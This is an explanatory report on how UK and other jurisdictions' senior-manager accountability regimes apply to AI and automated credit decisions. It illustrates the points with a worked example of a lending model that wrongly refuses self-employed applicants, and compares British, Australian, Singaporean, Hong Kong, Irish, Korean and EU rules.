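The PRA's definition of a model is broad enough to include much of today's AI. It covers systems with qualitative output, such as those that recommend products to customers. Eleven respondents to the draft commented on AI. They broadly agreed that the principles were sufficient, but warned that some models are hard to explain and others change frequently. The PRA expects firms to manage the risk that many small recalibrations will add up to a large, untested change.

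In January 2026, the original text of the PRA's *SS1/23* (2023) was still the current version on its official page. The PRA held two meetings with chief risk officers from 21 firms in October 2025 about applying the statement to AI, and has signalled that it may extend the principles to more firms. Addleshaw Goddard warns in its briefing that the statement predates widespread use of generative AI and does not explicitly address all of the technology's risks.

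### Algorithmic trading

Trading is the other area where specific people are named as responsible, and there they include more junior staff. The PRA set out its expectations for algorithmic trading in a 2018 supervisory statement, SS5/18. A firm should identify which senior managers are responsible for algorithmic trading, and its board should approve how the firm governs it. The firm should also keep an inventory of its algorithms, test them before use and be able to shut them off quickly.

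The FCA requires firms to certify staff below senior manager level who approve the deployment of a trading algorithm or a significant change to one. Firms must also certify those who monitor whether an algorithm still complies with the firm's obligations. The duty of responsibility does not apply to these staff, but the FCA could use the conduct rules against someone who approved a change without due care.

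Someone who approves a change to a trading algorithm needs a certificate for that task, but consumer lending has no such requirement, even for a change to a model that refuses thousands of loans. Mondaq's article reports that the regulators were considering a certification function for AI, possibly similar to the one for trading, as an alternative to a prescribed responsibility. Such a function would have identified the people closest to the decision while leaving the head of lending responsible for the system, and so avoided the main objection to an AI chief.

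SS5/18 is older than the language models firms now use, and an inventory of algorithms is easier to keep when each algorithm is a distinct program that changes only when someone changes it. The two statements can also overlap. The PRA considers that a complex electronic trading system may count as a model, so a bank might have one senior manager answering for trading algorithms and another for model risk. The government plans to take certification out of statute, which would leave the future of the certificates to the regulators' own rules.

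### Systems bought from outside

When a bank outsources an AI system, its own senior managers still answer to the regulator for it. The supplier's engineers are not among them, and the supplier may not be a regulated firm. The bank, not the supplier, promised to treat its customers properly. A contract can make the supplier pay for its mistakes, but it can't transfer the bank's regulatory duties or a senior manager's Statement of Responsibilities.

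The PRA states in SS1/23 that boards and senior management remain ultimately responsible for model risk when they use a third party. A bank should make sure that a supplier's model has been validated to the same standard as its own models, check that the supplier's data and assumptions suit its customers, and keep monitoring the model's results using its own outcomes.

The last of these is the most useful because it does not require the supplier's proprietary information. The PRA accepts that suppliers need not disclose such information and that their documentation will seldom be as detailed as a bank's own, but it asks for enough detail to validate the bank's use of the model. A head of lending who cannot see inside a bought model can still count how many self-employed applicants it refuses and have an underwriter review a sample.

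Respondents to the 2022 discussion paper complained that suppliers did not always provide enough information for effective governance, and some said that not every firm had the expertise to assess what it was buying. Firms also have little bargaining power over the largest suppliers. In the 2026 survey, three companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, according to 凤凰网. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long term impact of AI* records that the trade body's members wanted more clarity on how the Senior Managers and Certification Regime applies where supply chains are complex and technology providers are unregulated.

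A senior manager in this position can still have the bank buy a different system, or use this one only for tasks where staff can check the results. If the bank goes ahead with a system it cannot examine, the manager who approved that use will have to explain why.

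## What counts as reasonable steps when a system makes or shapes the decision?

A head of lending who lets a model decide on loans is still accountable for those decisions, and the FCA's guidance implies that she has delegated to the people who run the model. She has to supervise the model's decisions as well as those people, because none of them decides whether a particular applicant gets a loan. The usual ways of supervising a subordinate work less well on a model.

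### How a system differs from a subordinate

When an underwriter refuses a loan, the manager can ask why, press on a weak answer, and judge from the exchange whether the underwriter knows the job. With a scoring model, the manager can at most see which inputs lowered the score. If the model misreads an applicant's income as too low, the stated reason will be "low income", which is wrong but looks ordinary. A language model can produce a longer explanation, but it generates that explanation the way it generates any other text, and it may not match what produced the recommendation.

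A system can also change suddenly after it has been tested, because a supplier may replace the model behind it or alter the data that feeds it. Tests on the old version are then weak evidence about the new one, and a manager who still relies on them has not adequately checked the system in use.

A model can also repeat an error on a larger scale than one person would. An underwriter who misunderstands self-employment income might refuse a few dozen people, and a colleague would probably decide similar cases differently, so somebody would notice the inconsistency. The lender's model wrongly refused about 50 people a day for four months, and because it treated them all alike, there was no such inconsistency to notice.

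In other respects a system is easier to supervise. Before it decides any real cases, the lender can run it on 10,000 past applications. Staff can change one detail in an application to see whether the decision changes, and they can keep a complete log. Nobody could do this with a human underwriter. These advantages may not help the manager, though, because if a check costs little and would have caught the error, it is hard to argue that ordering it was too much to expect of a competent manager.

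### From the Treasury Committee to the Mills Review

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year. The guidance was to explain how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI, and what level of assurance the FCA expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that firms needed this because, although they had welcomed the FCA's refusal to write AI-specific rules, they found it hard to tell how the existing rules applied to new and untested uses.

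Addleshaw Goddard notes that the FCA promised more guidance but no new rules. *AI in asset management*, by the accountancy firm Buzzacott, reports that the FCA asked the industry in May what good practice looks like and confirmed in June that it had no plans for AI-specific rules. That month, Henrike Mueller, who leads the FCA's scheme for testing AI systems in live use, wrote that the coming publication needed to "answer the most urgent questions" (reported in FOW, 2026).

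The Mills Review, published in July, examined how well the regime works at each level of AI autonomy. It found that the regime works effectively when the human is an operator, collaborator or consultant, although a consultant may need to challenge the AI's output. When the human is an approver, accountability stays clear but oversight becomes harder. The regime comes under pressure when the human is an observer, because firms will probably struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. The review attributes this to the opacity of more autonomous systems and to factors such as model drift, in which a model gradually loses accuracy as conditions diverge from its training data.

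Mills describes two possible gaps. The regulator might be unable to identify who was responsible in practice, or the responsible person might be unable to exercise control. The first seems less worrying, because a Statement of Responsibilities names someone however the model works, and Mills himself rates accountability as clear at all five levels. The second is more serious, because a manager could be clearly answerable for decisions she has no practical way to influence.

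Consumer lending already faces this pressure. A lender's head of consumer lending already observes decisions that a system makes. Lenders have worked this way for years, using scoring models simple enough for a specialist to inspect. The difficulty grows when a lender replaces such a model with one that nobody can inspect in the same way.

No firm told Mills that the accountability model should change, but respondents asked for clearer guidance on reasonable steps, which they said would give firms more confidence to adopt autonomous systems. Respondents have an interest in learning the minimum they must do, but a manager facing an unlimited fine can fairly ask what the regulator expects. Mills also suggests that the pressure could ease if future AI models are less opaque, or if better assurance tools let managers check systems, including those from outside suppliers, before and during use.

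He also sees a case for personal accountability if firms start racing each other to adopt AI. A firm might treat fines as a cost of growth, but its managers would remain personally accountable.

### The FCA's October and November publications

On 19 October the FCA published its examples of good and poor practice, which it took from supervision, discussions with industry and firms' tests in its AI Lab. The examples cover governance and accountability, operational resilience, and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

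The governance failings were fairly basic. *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) reproduces a press alert that lists weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. The FCA also saw a risk of "overreliance" on AI suppliers, according to *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026). That risk is widespread because most firms rely mainly on their suppliers' assurances.

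A manager can infer some reasonable steps from these failings. If unclear accountability is poor practice, she should make sure each system in her area has a named owner. If gaps in monitoring are poor practice, she should know who monitors each system and what they look at. It is much harder to infer from the failings how much monitoring is enough.

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed on 24 November and is addressed to regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms that plan to offer AI agents. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, the regulator's main concern is agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange loans or make investments. The regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible, whether the firm built the system or bought it.

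Albu reports that firms must show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and what controls those risks require, both in real time and under stress. A senior manager can use these points as a short list of questions to ask about any system. Stress matters because a control that works in normal conditions may fail when applications triple or a supplier's service goes down. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that firms should consider the resilience of their commercial partners as well as their own.

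The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who send their own agents. A firm will need to establish that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has allowed the agent to do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. It should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and what liability it would take on by doing so. The regulator's separate advice to consumers describes several ways of authorising an agent, such as approving each transaction or letting the agent act within preset limits. O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that at the end of the month the FCA again stressed that agents need clear limits.

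### Is this what the Committee asked for?

Latham & Watkins treats the October examples as usable guidance. LawFuel reports that Latham expects closer supervision of AI and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations. In Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone welcomes the publication as a timely reminder that firms need clear accountability and proper controls. But the BCLP lawyer Rundle thinks the examples clarify little. Latham, Broadstone and BCLP all advise financial firms, so none of these views is disinterested.

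Rundle is probably right about the position of senior managers. Examples of good and poor practice show what conduct the FCA likes and what conduct falls short, but most managers work somewhere between the two, and that is where a dispute over reasonable steps would arise. If a lender monitored its model every quarter, while the best firms did so daily and the worst not at all, the examples would not settle whether its manager had done enough.

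The FCA has reasons not to specify exactly which steps are reasonable. A detailed list would quickly become outdated, and managers might complete it without thinking about their own systems. It would also fit neither a large bank nor a small lender well. But the Committee asked what level of assurance is expected from senior managers, and examples of how firms behave show this only indirectly. The FCA could say more without writing a checklist, for instance by describing a fictional failure and explaining which managers it would pursue and why.

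The examples may still protect managers who follow them, since the FCA does not act against behaviour that it considers in line with the guidance published at the time. But the FCA updated the page of examples on 1 December, six weeks after publishing it, so a manager who relies on an example should keep a dated copy.

Enforcement may provide more detail on what counts as reasonable steps. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect the FCA to act on failings it has detected at more than 200 firms. Cases would clarify what is required of managers, but those found to have fallen short would bear the consequences.

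### A credit model from approval to harm

Until then, managers have to combine the regulators' general guidance with legal advice and common sense. *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK*, from the law firm Kennedys, recommends that firms keep evidence of who owns a system, who approved it, how they control changes, and how they monitor for drift and harm. *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, advises firms to understand where a model's training data came from and what its limitations are.

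The table applies this to the lender in the running example. "Guidance" means material from a regulator, "legal advice" means a law firm's reading of the rules, and "inference" means a step reasoned from the general standard.

| Stage | What the manager should ask | What would show it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | What can the model decide alone, and who can stop it? | An approval paper with a named owner, permitted uses and limits | Guidance on agents, extended by inference; legal advice on ownership |
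| Testing | Which kinds of applicant did the tests cover? | An independent report with results for each group | Guidance for some banks; inference for other lenders |
| Launch | What result would make us step in? | Alert levels, and the name of the person who receives the alerts | Guidance on monitoring; inference on alert levels |
| Supplier update | What changed, and which decisions come out differently? | The supplier's notice and a comparison of old and new decisions | Guidance on suppliers; legal advice on change control; inference on the comparison |
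| Drift | Have the applicants changed, or has the model? | Refusal rates by group, and the results of rescoring old applications | Legal advice on monitoring; inference on rescoring |
| Harm | How many people, since when, and can we stop it today? | A dated log, the decision to intervene, the report to the FCA and a plan for redress | Guidance on investigation, disclosure and redress; inference on timing |

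### Approval and testing

When a head of consumer lending approves a model that will grant and refuse personal loans without an underwriter, she changes the lender's policy on whom it lends to, even if the proposal describes a technology project. WilmerHale warns that firms risk enforcement if they do not treat AI decisions as governed business decisions. A committee should examine such a model as carefully as it would an increase in the minimum income for a loan.

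The best record of her approval would show that a question she asked led to a change. For example, the minutes might note that she asked what happens to applicants with two sources of income, and that the data team then sent those cases to underwriters. Minutes that record only "approved" provide little evidence that she questioned what she was approving.

The FCA does not expect a manager to master the technical details of a model, but it isn't clear how much she has to understand before she approves it. Suppose she must choose between a model that a specialist can explain and one that nobody can explain but that predicts defaults slightly better. She could defend either choice if she had considered the difference and, if she chose the opaque model, tightened the checks on it. It is unclear how much extra accuracy would justify the loss of explanation.

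She needs test results for each main type of applicant, because a model can be accurate overall and still often be wrong about one group. If one applicant in ten is self-employed, a model that is right about every employee and wrong about one self-employed applicant in five is still 98% accurate. The results should come from someone who did not build the model. The PRA's guidance on model risk calls for independent validation, but covers only certain banks. A manager at another lender is not bound by it, but could reasonably take it as a sign of what competent managers do.

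Freshfields, another law firm, reports that the FCA received 67 responses on its plan to help firms test AI in live use, and that respondents wanted decisions such as credit approvals to be a priority. A lender would find it hard to argue later that nobody regarded these decisions as risky. Taking part in the scheme would be good evidence of care, but it is unclear whether it would protect a manager if the model later failed.

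No lender can test every possible group of applicants, because there are too many combinations of job, age, region, income and other traits. Self-employed people are an obvious group to test, since any experienced lender knows that their incomes are irregular. A manager who missed an error affecting only a narrow group that lenders had no particular reason to test would have a much better defence than one who missed an error affecting self-employed applicants.

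### Launch and the supplier's update

Before launch, the manager should decide what result would make her intervene. The Consumer Duty already requires firms to monitor customer outcomes and fix problems, as Business Quarter notes. Setting alert levels in advance is an inference from that requirement, but it is useful because people can easily explain away a bad result after seeing it. For example, if any group's refusal rate rises by five percentage points within a week, the lender might require a review by a named person with the power to pause the model.

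She also needs someone to review refusals specifically. The lender finds out that the model accepted a bad borrower when the borrower stops paying, but it normally can't tell when the model has refused a good one, because there is no loan to repay.

A small sample can reveal such errors if the lender chooses it well. Suppose the lender refuses 7,000 people a week, of whom 1,000 are self-employed, and 350 of those 1,000 should have got a loan. A random sample of 20 from all the refusals would contain about one wrongful refusal, which a reviewer might dismiss as a borderline case. A random sample of 20 from the self-employed refusals would contain about seven. No British rule sets how many automated refusals a lender must review, so a manager cannot rely on having met a minimum, whether she reviews none or 20 a week.

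Six months after launch, the company that supplies the lender's credit records changes how it reports income. Many self-employed people trade through their own company and pay themselves a small salary and larger dividends. The supplier used to report the total, but now reports the two amounts separately. The lender's data team updates the model for the new format but mistakenly has it read only the salary. An applicant with a salary of £12,000 and dividends of £30,000 now appears to earn £12,000.

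The manager does not need to understand the code to ask which decisions would change. The data team could take last month's applicants, score them with the old records and the old model, then with the new records and the updated model, and list everyone whose result changed. The list would include hundreds of self-employed people. The regulators have made clear that a firm remains responsible for systems it buys, and the FCA's warning about overreliance suggests that the supplier's assurance would not be enough. It is still an inference that reasonable steps would include this comparison, though a strong one, because the comparison is quick and cheap.

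She should also ask whether the lender can reverse the update. Here it can't go back to the old model, because the old model can't read the new records. If nobody has considered this beforehand, the lender may discover it only when it needs to reverse the update. One solution would be to have enough underwriters available to take over the affected cases.

Unannounced updates are harder to deal with. The manager can insist that the contract require notice, or have staff run the same test applications every morning and look for changed results. Whether a reasonable manager must do this daily testing is unsettled, and probably depends on how often the supplier makes changes and how much harm a bad one could do. She can't personally examine every minor update, so someone has to decide which ones reach her. If a subordinate wrongly classed this update as minor, the case against her would depend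 on whether the criteria she had approved were sensible.

### Drift and harm

A month later, refusals of self-employed applicants have risen sharply. The data team blames drift, since more people with irregular incomes are applying. This explanation is reasonable and may be partly true. If a popular AI agent began sending its users to the lender, the mix of applicants might change considerably within a week.

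The manager can test the explanation by having the team rescore people the lender accepted last year. If the model now refuses many of them although their finances have not changed, new kinds of applicant cannot be the cause. Law firms advise monitoring for drift, and the PRA's principles contain similar advice, but rescoring old applications is an inference from the manager's duty to test what she is told.

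The FCA criticises managers who accept implausible explanations, but it is less clear how far they must test a plausible one. The Pottage decision allows managers a range of reasonable responses, so accepting the team's account for a few weeks while asking for more data might well fall within that range. Still accepting it in the third month, with refusals rising and complaints coming in, would be much harder to defend.

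In the fourth month an underwriter handling a complaint notices that the applicant's dividends are missing. The manager first has to stop the wrongful refusals, which she can do by sending self-employed applicants to underwriters while the model handles everyone else. She then has to find out how many people the error affected and when it began, make sure the lender reconsiders their applications, and tell the FCA what it would reasonably expect to know. General guidance on the conduct rules and the Consumer Duty supports all of these steps.

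Guidance does not specify how certain she must be before she intervenes. Waiting two weeks for a full investigation would mean about 700 more wrongful refusals. Sending one group of applicants to underwriters costs little, so she should probably do it on a well-founded suspicion. Suspending the whole model would delay thousands of other people's loans, so she could reasonably want stronger evidence first. A dated log of what she knew and decided would help her here, because an investigator will know the outcome, which she did not know when she made the decision.

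The FCA would also need a breach by the lender before it could use the duty of responsibility against her. Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025) suggests that a firm could breach the FCA's principles on skill and care and on management and control if it does not understand how a model reaches its decisions or does not monitor the output. A lender that failed to notice 6,000 wrongful refusals would be exposed for poor monitoring, even if it understood how the model worked.

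The manager and the FCA could still disagree about whether better supervision would have made a difference. Suppose she never read the weekly reports, but they gave only an overall refusal rate and would not have revealed the error. She could argue that reading them would have changed nothing. The FCA could reply that a competent manager would have read them, seen that they were useless, and asked for better ones.

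## How do regimes outside the UK treat automated decisions?

Australia's statute, unlike the British one, lists what reasonable steps include. Singapore and Hong Kong also ask firms to name responsible executives, but through guidance. The European Union has detailed rules on AI that bind firms far more than individuals. None of these places has written AI into its accountability regime. Regulators have dealt with it in separate letters, circulars and guidelines, and managers have to work out for themselves how these relate to their personal duties.

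### Australia's move from BEAR to the FAR

Australia's first regime, the Banking Executive Accountability Regime (BEAR), covered only banks and other deposit-takers. It began with the largest banks in July 2018, while a royal commission was hearing evidence of misconduct across the financial industry. The commission recommended extending BEAR to the other industries that the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises (Australian Government, 2024). Parliament replaced BEAR with the Financial Accountability Regime (FAR), which APRA runs jointly with the conduct regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC).

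The Australian Government's *Financial Accountability Regime Act 2023* has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and the trustees of superannuation (pension) funds since March 2025. It is narrower than the UK regime. The lender in the running example would be covered only if it took deposits or was an important subsidiary of a firm that the Act covers.

An accountable person is mainly someone with "actual or effective" senior executive responsibility for running the firm or a substantial part of it, whatever their job title. A chief data officer who in practice runs a bank's lending models may be an accountable person, even if the organisation chart doesn't show it. The firm must also make sure that its accountable persons' responsibilities together cover every part of its operations, so on paper every AI system has someone accountable for it. If the regulator objects to how a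 firm has divided responsibilities, it can direct the firm to reassign one.

Accountable persons must act with honesty, integrity and due skill, care and diligence, and deal openly with the regulator. They must also take reasonable steps to prevent matters that would damage the firm's prudential standing or reputation, or result in a material breach of certain financial laws.

The Australian duty to prevent trouble also covers matters that "would be likely to" have these results, so it does not depend on the firm having broken a rule. Suppose an auditor finds serious flaws in a bank's new credit model the day before launch. The bank has harmed no customer and broken no law, so the British duty of responsibility would not apply, although the conduct rules might. An Australian regulator could still ask whether the executive in charge had done enough to stop such a model getting that close to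 launch.

The duty also applies only if the likely breach is material and involves a law on the Act's list, which includes banking, insurance and consumer credit legislation. The list has no discrimination or privacy statute, although these are two of the more obvious grounds for complaint about a biased model. Its broader categories may still cover some discrimination and privacy breaches, and an executive who ignored bias could also have failed to show due care.

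Under the Act, if two accountable persons have the same responsibility, each is answerable "as if it were solely that person's responsibility", so an executive can't plead that a colleague was equally in charge. This rule is less helpful with AI, because the executives whose departments buy, test and use a system probably have different responsibilities for it. Each can still argue that the failure happened in an area that another executive was responsible for.

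### The statutory list of reasonable steps

Under Australia's statute, taking reasonable steps on a matter includes having appropriate governance, control and risk management, safeguards against inappropriate delegation, and appropriate procedures for finding and fixing problems. It also includes taking appropriate action when someone breaks the rules or may have done so.

The list would require the lender to have someone who owns the model and controls changes to it, and a procedure that can find wrongful refusals. A manager without such a procedure would struggle to argue that she had taken reasonable steps, because the Act includes the procedure in its definition of reasonable steps. In Britain, the FCA would have to argue from its guidance and the circumstances that she had not taken them.

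Even so, the list is less definite than it looks. Three of the four items use the word "appropriate" and the other uses "inappropriate", so parties to a dispute over a quarterly check would argue about whether it was appropriate instead of whether it was reasonable. The list is also open-ended, so an executive could do everything on it and still fall short because of something it leaves out.

The Australian wording on delegation refers only to "delegations of responsibility", without specifying to whom or what, while the FCA's guidance refers throughout to individuals. An Australian regulator could therefore argue that letting a model refuse loans without human review was itself an inappropriate delegation. An executive could reply that she delegated a task, kept the responsibility, and gave the people running the model clear instructions. The executive's reading seems more natural, since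 a model can't hold a responsibility, but the wording also allows the regulator's.

Australian executives have also been studying the British cases. *Financial Accountability Regime* (2025), a comparison of the two regimes, warns that the standard is subjective and that regulators may judge events with hindsight. It advises accountable persons to use UK enforcement outcomes to decide what to do and how to show that they did it. This advice is sensible but has limits. The obligations are similar, but a British decision does not bind an Australian regulator or court, and British regulators have no statutory list to apply.

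### Pay and disqualification

An Australian executive who fails to meet these obligations may lose variable pay or be disqualified. The Act makes the firm liable to a civil penalty for its own failures, but the Act's outline of the consequences for an accountable person mentions no fine. By contrast, British regulators can fine a senior manager without limit.

The firm must defer at least 40% of an accountable person's variable pay for a minimum of four years. It need not defer anything if the 40% would come to less than A$50,000, which exempts variable pay below A$125,000, unless the government sets a different threshold. The four years normally run from the start of the performance period, so an executive may wait only about three years after the bonus year ends.

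If the executive fails to meet an obligation, the firm's pay policy must require it to cut the executive's bonus in proportion to the failure, to zero if necessary. The cut can come out of a different year's bonus. If the firm suspects a failure when the four years end, it must keep holding the money until it decides whether there was one.

The delay suits automated systems because their errors can take a long time to surface. A life insurer might not discover for three years that a model had mispriced a group of customers, and by then it would have paid out an ordinary bonus. But the firm, not the regulator, first has to decide that its executive failed, and it may hesitate to make a finding that a regulator or a customer's lawyer could use against it.

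The regulator decides whether to disqualify someone from serving as an accountable person, and the disqualification can apply to a particular firm. For a senior executive whose bonus is small or has already been paid, disqualification is a more serious threat than losing bonus pay. In *FAR horizon*, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin reviewed how the regulators had administered BEAR to judge how they might use these powers.

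### What APRA and ASIC say about AI

On 30 April 2026 APRA wrote to every firm it regulates about AI (APRA, 2026), after looking closely at selected large banks, insurers and superannuation trustees in late 2025. *APRA's AI letter* (Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) describes the letter as APRA's first published expectations specifically about AI for boards and accountable executives.

All the firms APRA examined were adopting AI, and some were trying it out to process loans and sort insurance claims. Many boards still lacked the technical knowledge to challenge what they were told. They relied too much on suppliers' presentations and did not examine risks such as unpredictable AI behaviour closely enough. Firms tended to treat AI as "just another technology", and few had turned their general principles into working controls.

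APRA's expectations are more specific than the FCA's list of failings in several places. APRA expects someone to own each system at every stage, from design to decommissioning. It also expects boards to oversee clearly defined triggers for action when a system does not work as expected, whereas British managers can only infer the need for such triggers.

APRA also reports in the letter that it found firms relying on occasional tests and samples, which it considers a poor fit for models that change and degrade over time. It wants firms to monitor models continuously, in proportion to how critical the use is. An Australian bank that tested its lending model only once a quarter would find that hard to defend, though APRA does not define "continuous", and a daily report might well be enough.

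In its letter, APRA also asks for "human involvement for high-risk decisions", but does not state which decisions are high-risk or what the human has to do. Two banks could therefore claim to follow the letter in different ways. One might decide that refusing a loan equivalent to £5,000 is routine, and that a weekly look at the totals counts as involvement. The other might have an underwriter read every refusal.

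The letter creates no new legal requirement, and APRA said in its press release that it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage". The letter does threaten stronger supervision and, where appropriate, enforcement against firms that fail to control AI risks. It addresses "accountable executives" but does not mention the FAR.

Law firms have told their clients that the accountability framework covers AI. MinterEllison's *APRA sharpens expectations on AI governance and risk management* argues that accountable persons need to continually understand how AI affects the functions they run. Thomsons' *From awareness to action* adds that what an AI tool tells customers about products or fees counts as the financial firm's own statement. This reading of the framework is very likely right, because the Act's duties cover everything in an executive's area, and a regulator deciding whether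 monitoring was "appropriate" would naturally start with what it had told the industry to do.

ASIC's concern dates from a 2024 review, which found that firms were adopting AI faster than they were improving their governance of it. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *AI governance*, Joe Longo, then ASIC's chair, told company directors in March 2026 that the review had revealed a growing gap between the two. On 8 May the regulator issued its *Open letter to AFS licensees and market participants* (2026), which deals with a narrower danger, the use of advanced AI models in cyberattacks.

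ASIC required firms to put that letter before their boards and risk committees. Corrs' *APRA and ASIC's coordinated approach to frontier AI* points out that this turned a general warning into an obligation with an audit trail. A director who attended that meeting can't later claim to have had no warning. Corrs also cites *ASIC v Bekier*, a 2026 Federal Court decision, for the point that directors' ordinary duty of care extends to overseeing technology and operational risk. That duty comes from company law and applies whether or not the FAR covers their firm.

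Neither regulator has yet published much on the fairness of individual automated decisions, which was the problem at the lender. That may change, because ASIC is to review how banks use AI and how it affects customers, with particular attention to emerging uses (iTnews, *ASIC to review banking sector AI use and customer impacts*).

### Singapore

Singapore chose guidance over a statutory duty. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published its Guidelines on Individual Accountability and Conduct in September 2020, and they took effect a year later. Clifford Chance's *MAS issues guidelines to strengthen culture of responsibility and ethical behaviour* (2020) lists the five outcomes firms should achieve. Firms should clearly identify the senior managers responsible for core functions, and hold them responsible for their staff and the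 business they run. The other three outcomes concern governance, staff whose work could seriously harm the firm or its customers, and the conduct of all other staff.

The guidelines do not define reasonable steps, and MAS describes them as neither exhaustive nor prescriptive. Firms with fewer than 50 employees would not normally have to adopt the detailed guidance, though they should still achieve the outcomes. Larger firms can leave out guidance they consider irrelevant if they can justify the omission.

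MAS's list of core management functions is useful for AI despite its age. It includes the chief information officer, chief information security officer, chief data officer and heads of business functions. The firm should specify what each is accountable for and have each acknowledge it. A Singaporean bank should therefore be able to identify who is accountable for the data a lending model uses and who is accountable for the lending. As in Britain, it could still find that neither person was monitoring loan refusals.

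Managers have no statutory duty of responsibility, so ignoring the guidelines does not breach one. MAS can act against individuals for misconduct or breaches, but only under powers in other laws. It also reviews firms' arrangements through its regular supervision. The pressure on individual managers is therefore mostly indirect, coming from MAS through their firms.

MAS consulted on a second set of guidelines, on AI, from November 2025 to January 2026 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* notes that this includes generative AI and AI agents. Their scope is much broader than that of the PRA's principles on model risk.

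Under the Monetary Authority of Singapore's guidelines, a financial firm's board and senior management should oversee AI risks "with clear accountabilities", and set the firm's appetite for those risks and the policies for managing them (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). Firms are accountable for AI in the services they deliver even when a third party built or runs it (CNA, 2026, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*).

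The guidelines' expectations on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on life cycle controls and the firm's capabilities apply a year later. In the year between, a senior manager could be clearly accountable for a lending model even though the guidelines do not yet expect the firm to have the full set of controls over it. This order makes sense because someone has to be in charge of building the controls, but a manager in that position would be wise not to wait for the second deadline.

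Tan also reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on whether AI agents need further guidance. In the meantime, firms can use a handbook with case studies that MAS developed with a consortium of 24 firms and published in March 2026. Neither document creates a personal penalty.

### Hong Kong

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission introduced its managers-in-charge regime in 2017. Securities firms must name a manager in charge of each of eight core functions, including key business lines, risk management, compliance and information technology. The regime is legally closer to Singapore's than to the UK's or Australia's, although Allen & Overy's *MAS drafts guidelines for management* groups all four together. The Commission created it by circular and added no new liability. Instead, the Commission relies on its existing powers to discipline people involved in managing a licensed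 firm. These include reprimands, bans and fines of up to HK$10 million or three times the profit made or loss avoided, whichever is greater.

The Commission explicitly addressed AI in a November 2024 circular, which covers firms that use generative AI language models in their regulated business. Senior management is responsible for ensuring that suitable staff oversee the models throughout their use. The Commission treats investment advice, recommendations and research as high-risk uses, for which a person should check the model's output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client.

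This is a more definite demand than anything in APRA's letter, because it specifies the decision, the check and when the check must happen. It is also narrow. The lender's refusals would fall outside the circular for two separate reasons, since a conventional scoring model is not a language model and the Commission does not supervise consumer lending. Even where the circular applies, a hurried check could satisfy its wording.

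### Ireland and South Korea

Ireland's regime is the closest to Britain's. Its Individual Accountability Framework Act 2023 created the Senior Executive Accountability Regime, which has applied to banks, insurers and certain investment firms since July 2024. According to legalblog.ie's *Individual Accountability*, senior executives have a "duty of responsibility" to take reasonable steps to prevent their firm from breaching financial services law. The Act also introduced conduct standards for people at a much wider range of firms. The Central Bank of Ireland can fine individuals up to €1 million and disqualify them from the industry.

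Before the reform, the Central Bank generally had to show that an individual had participated in the firm's wrongdoing. That would have been a serious obstacle in cases about automated systems, where the senior executive may have had no part in the error. Under the new duty, failing to supervise can be enough. The Act does not mention AI or set out reasonable steps in detail, so what they require depends on the circumstances and the Central Bank's guidance.

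South Korea changed its law on the governance of financial companies in 2024. Each firm must draw up a responsibilities map that assigns internal control duties to named executives, and the chief executive must oversee the whole arrangement. Banks and financial holding companies had to submit their maps by January 2025, followed in stages by insurers, securities firms and smaller institutions.

Korea's map of executives' duties must have no gaps or overlaps. Australia allows overlaps but makes each executive who shares a duty fully answerable for it. When several departments use the same AI system, the Korean rule requires the firm to decide in advance where each executive's duty ends. This makes it easier to identify the responsible executive afterwards, but an executive who notices a problem just outside their own area may leave it to someone else.

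Korean executives who neglect their duties can face sanctions ranging from a warning to dismissal, but the authorities may reduce or waive the penalty if the executive took considerable care. This is similar to the reasonable steps test, except that it affects the penalty as well as the judgement of whether the executive did wrong.

South Korea also has a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. It classes loan screening as "high-impact" AI, for which businesses must manage risks, be able to explain results and arrange human supervision. These duties fall on the business, which can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly US$20,000) if it defies a corrective order. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. For a bank executive, the responsibilities map creates a much greater personal risk than the AI law. The authorities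 could link the two laws, though, by treating poor supervision of a loan model as a failure of internal control.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers human oversight in more detail than any of the accountability regimes. Its high-risk category includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness and systems that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, avoid trusting its output too readily, override that output and stop the system.

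A lender that uses such a system is a "deployer" and has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These people do not have to be senior. If an overseer approves every refusal without reviewing it, the lender would ordinarily face the Act's penalties, which can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

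The AI Act requires someone to oversee the system but does not make a named executive answerable if the oversight is poor. Under the British regime, a named executive is accountable, but she must work out whether the system needs human oversight and how closely it should be watched. A bank operating in both places could use the AI Act's oversight requirements to guide what it does under the British regime. If European law expects overseers to have the authority to stop a credit model, a British manager would struggle to explain why her own overseers lack it.

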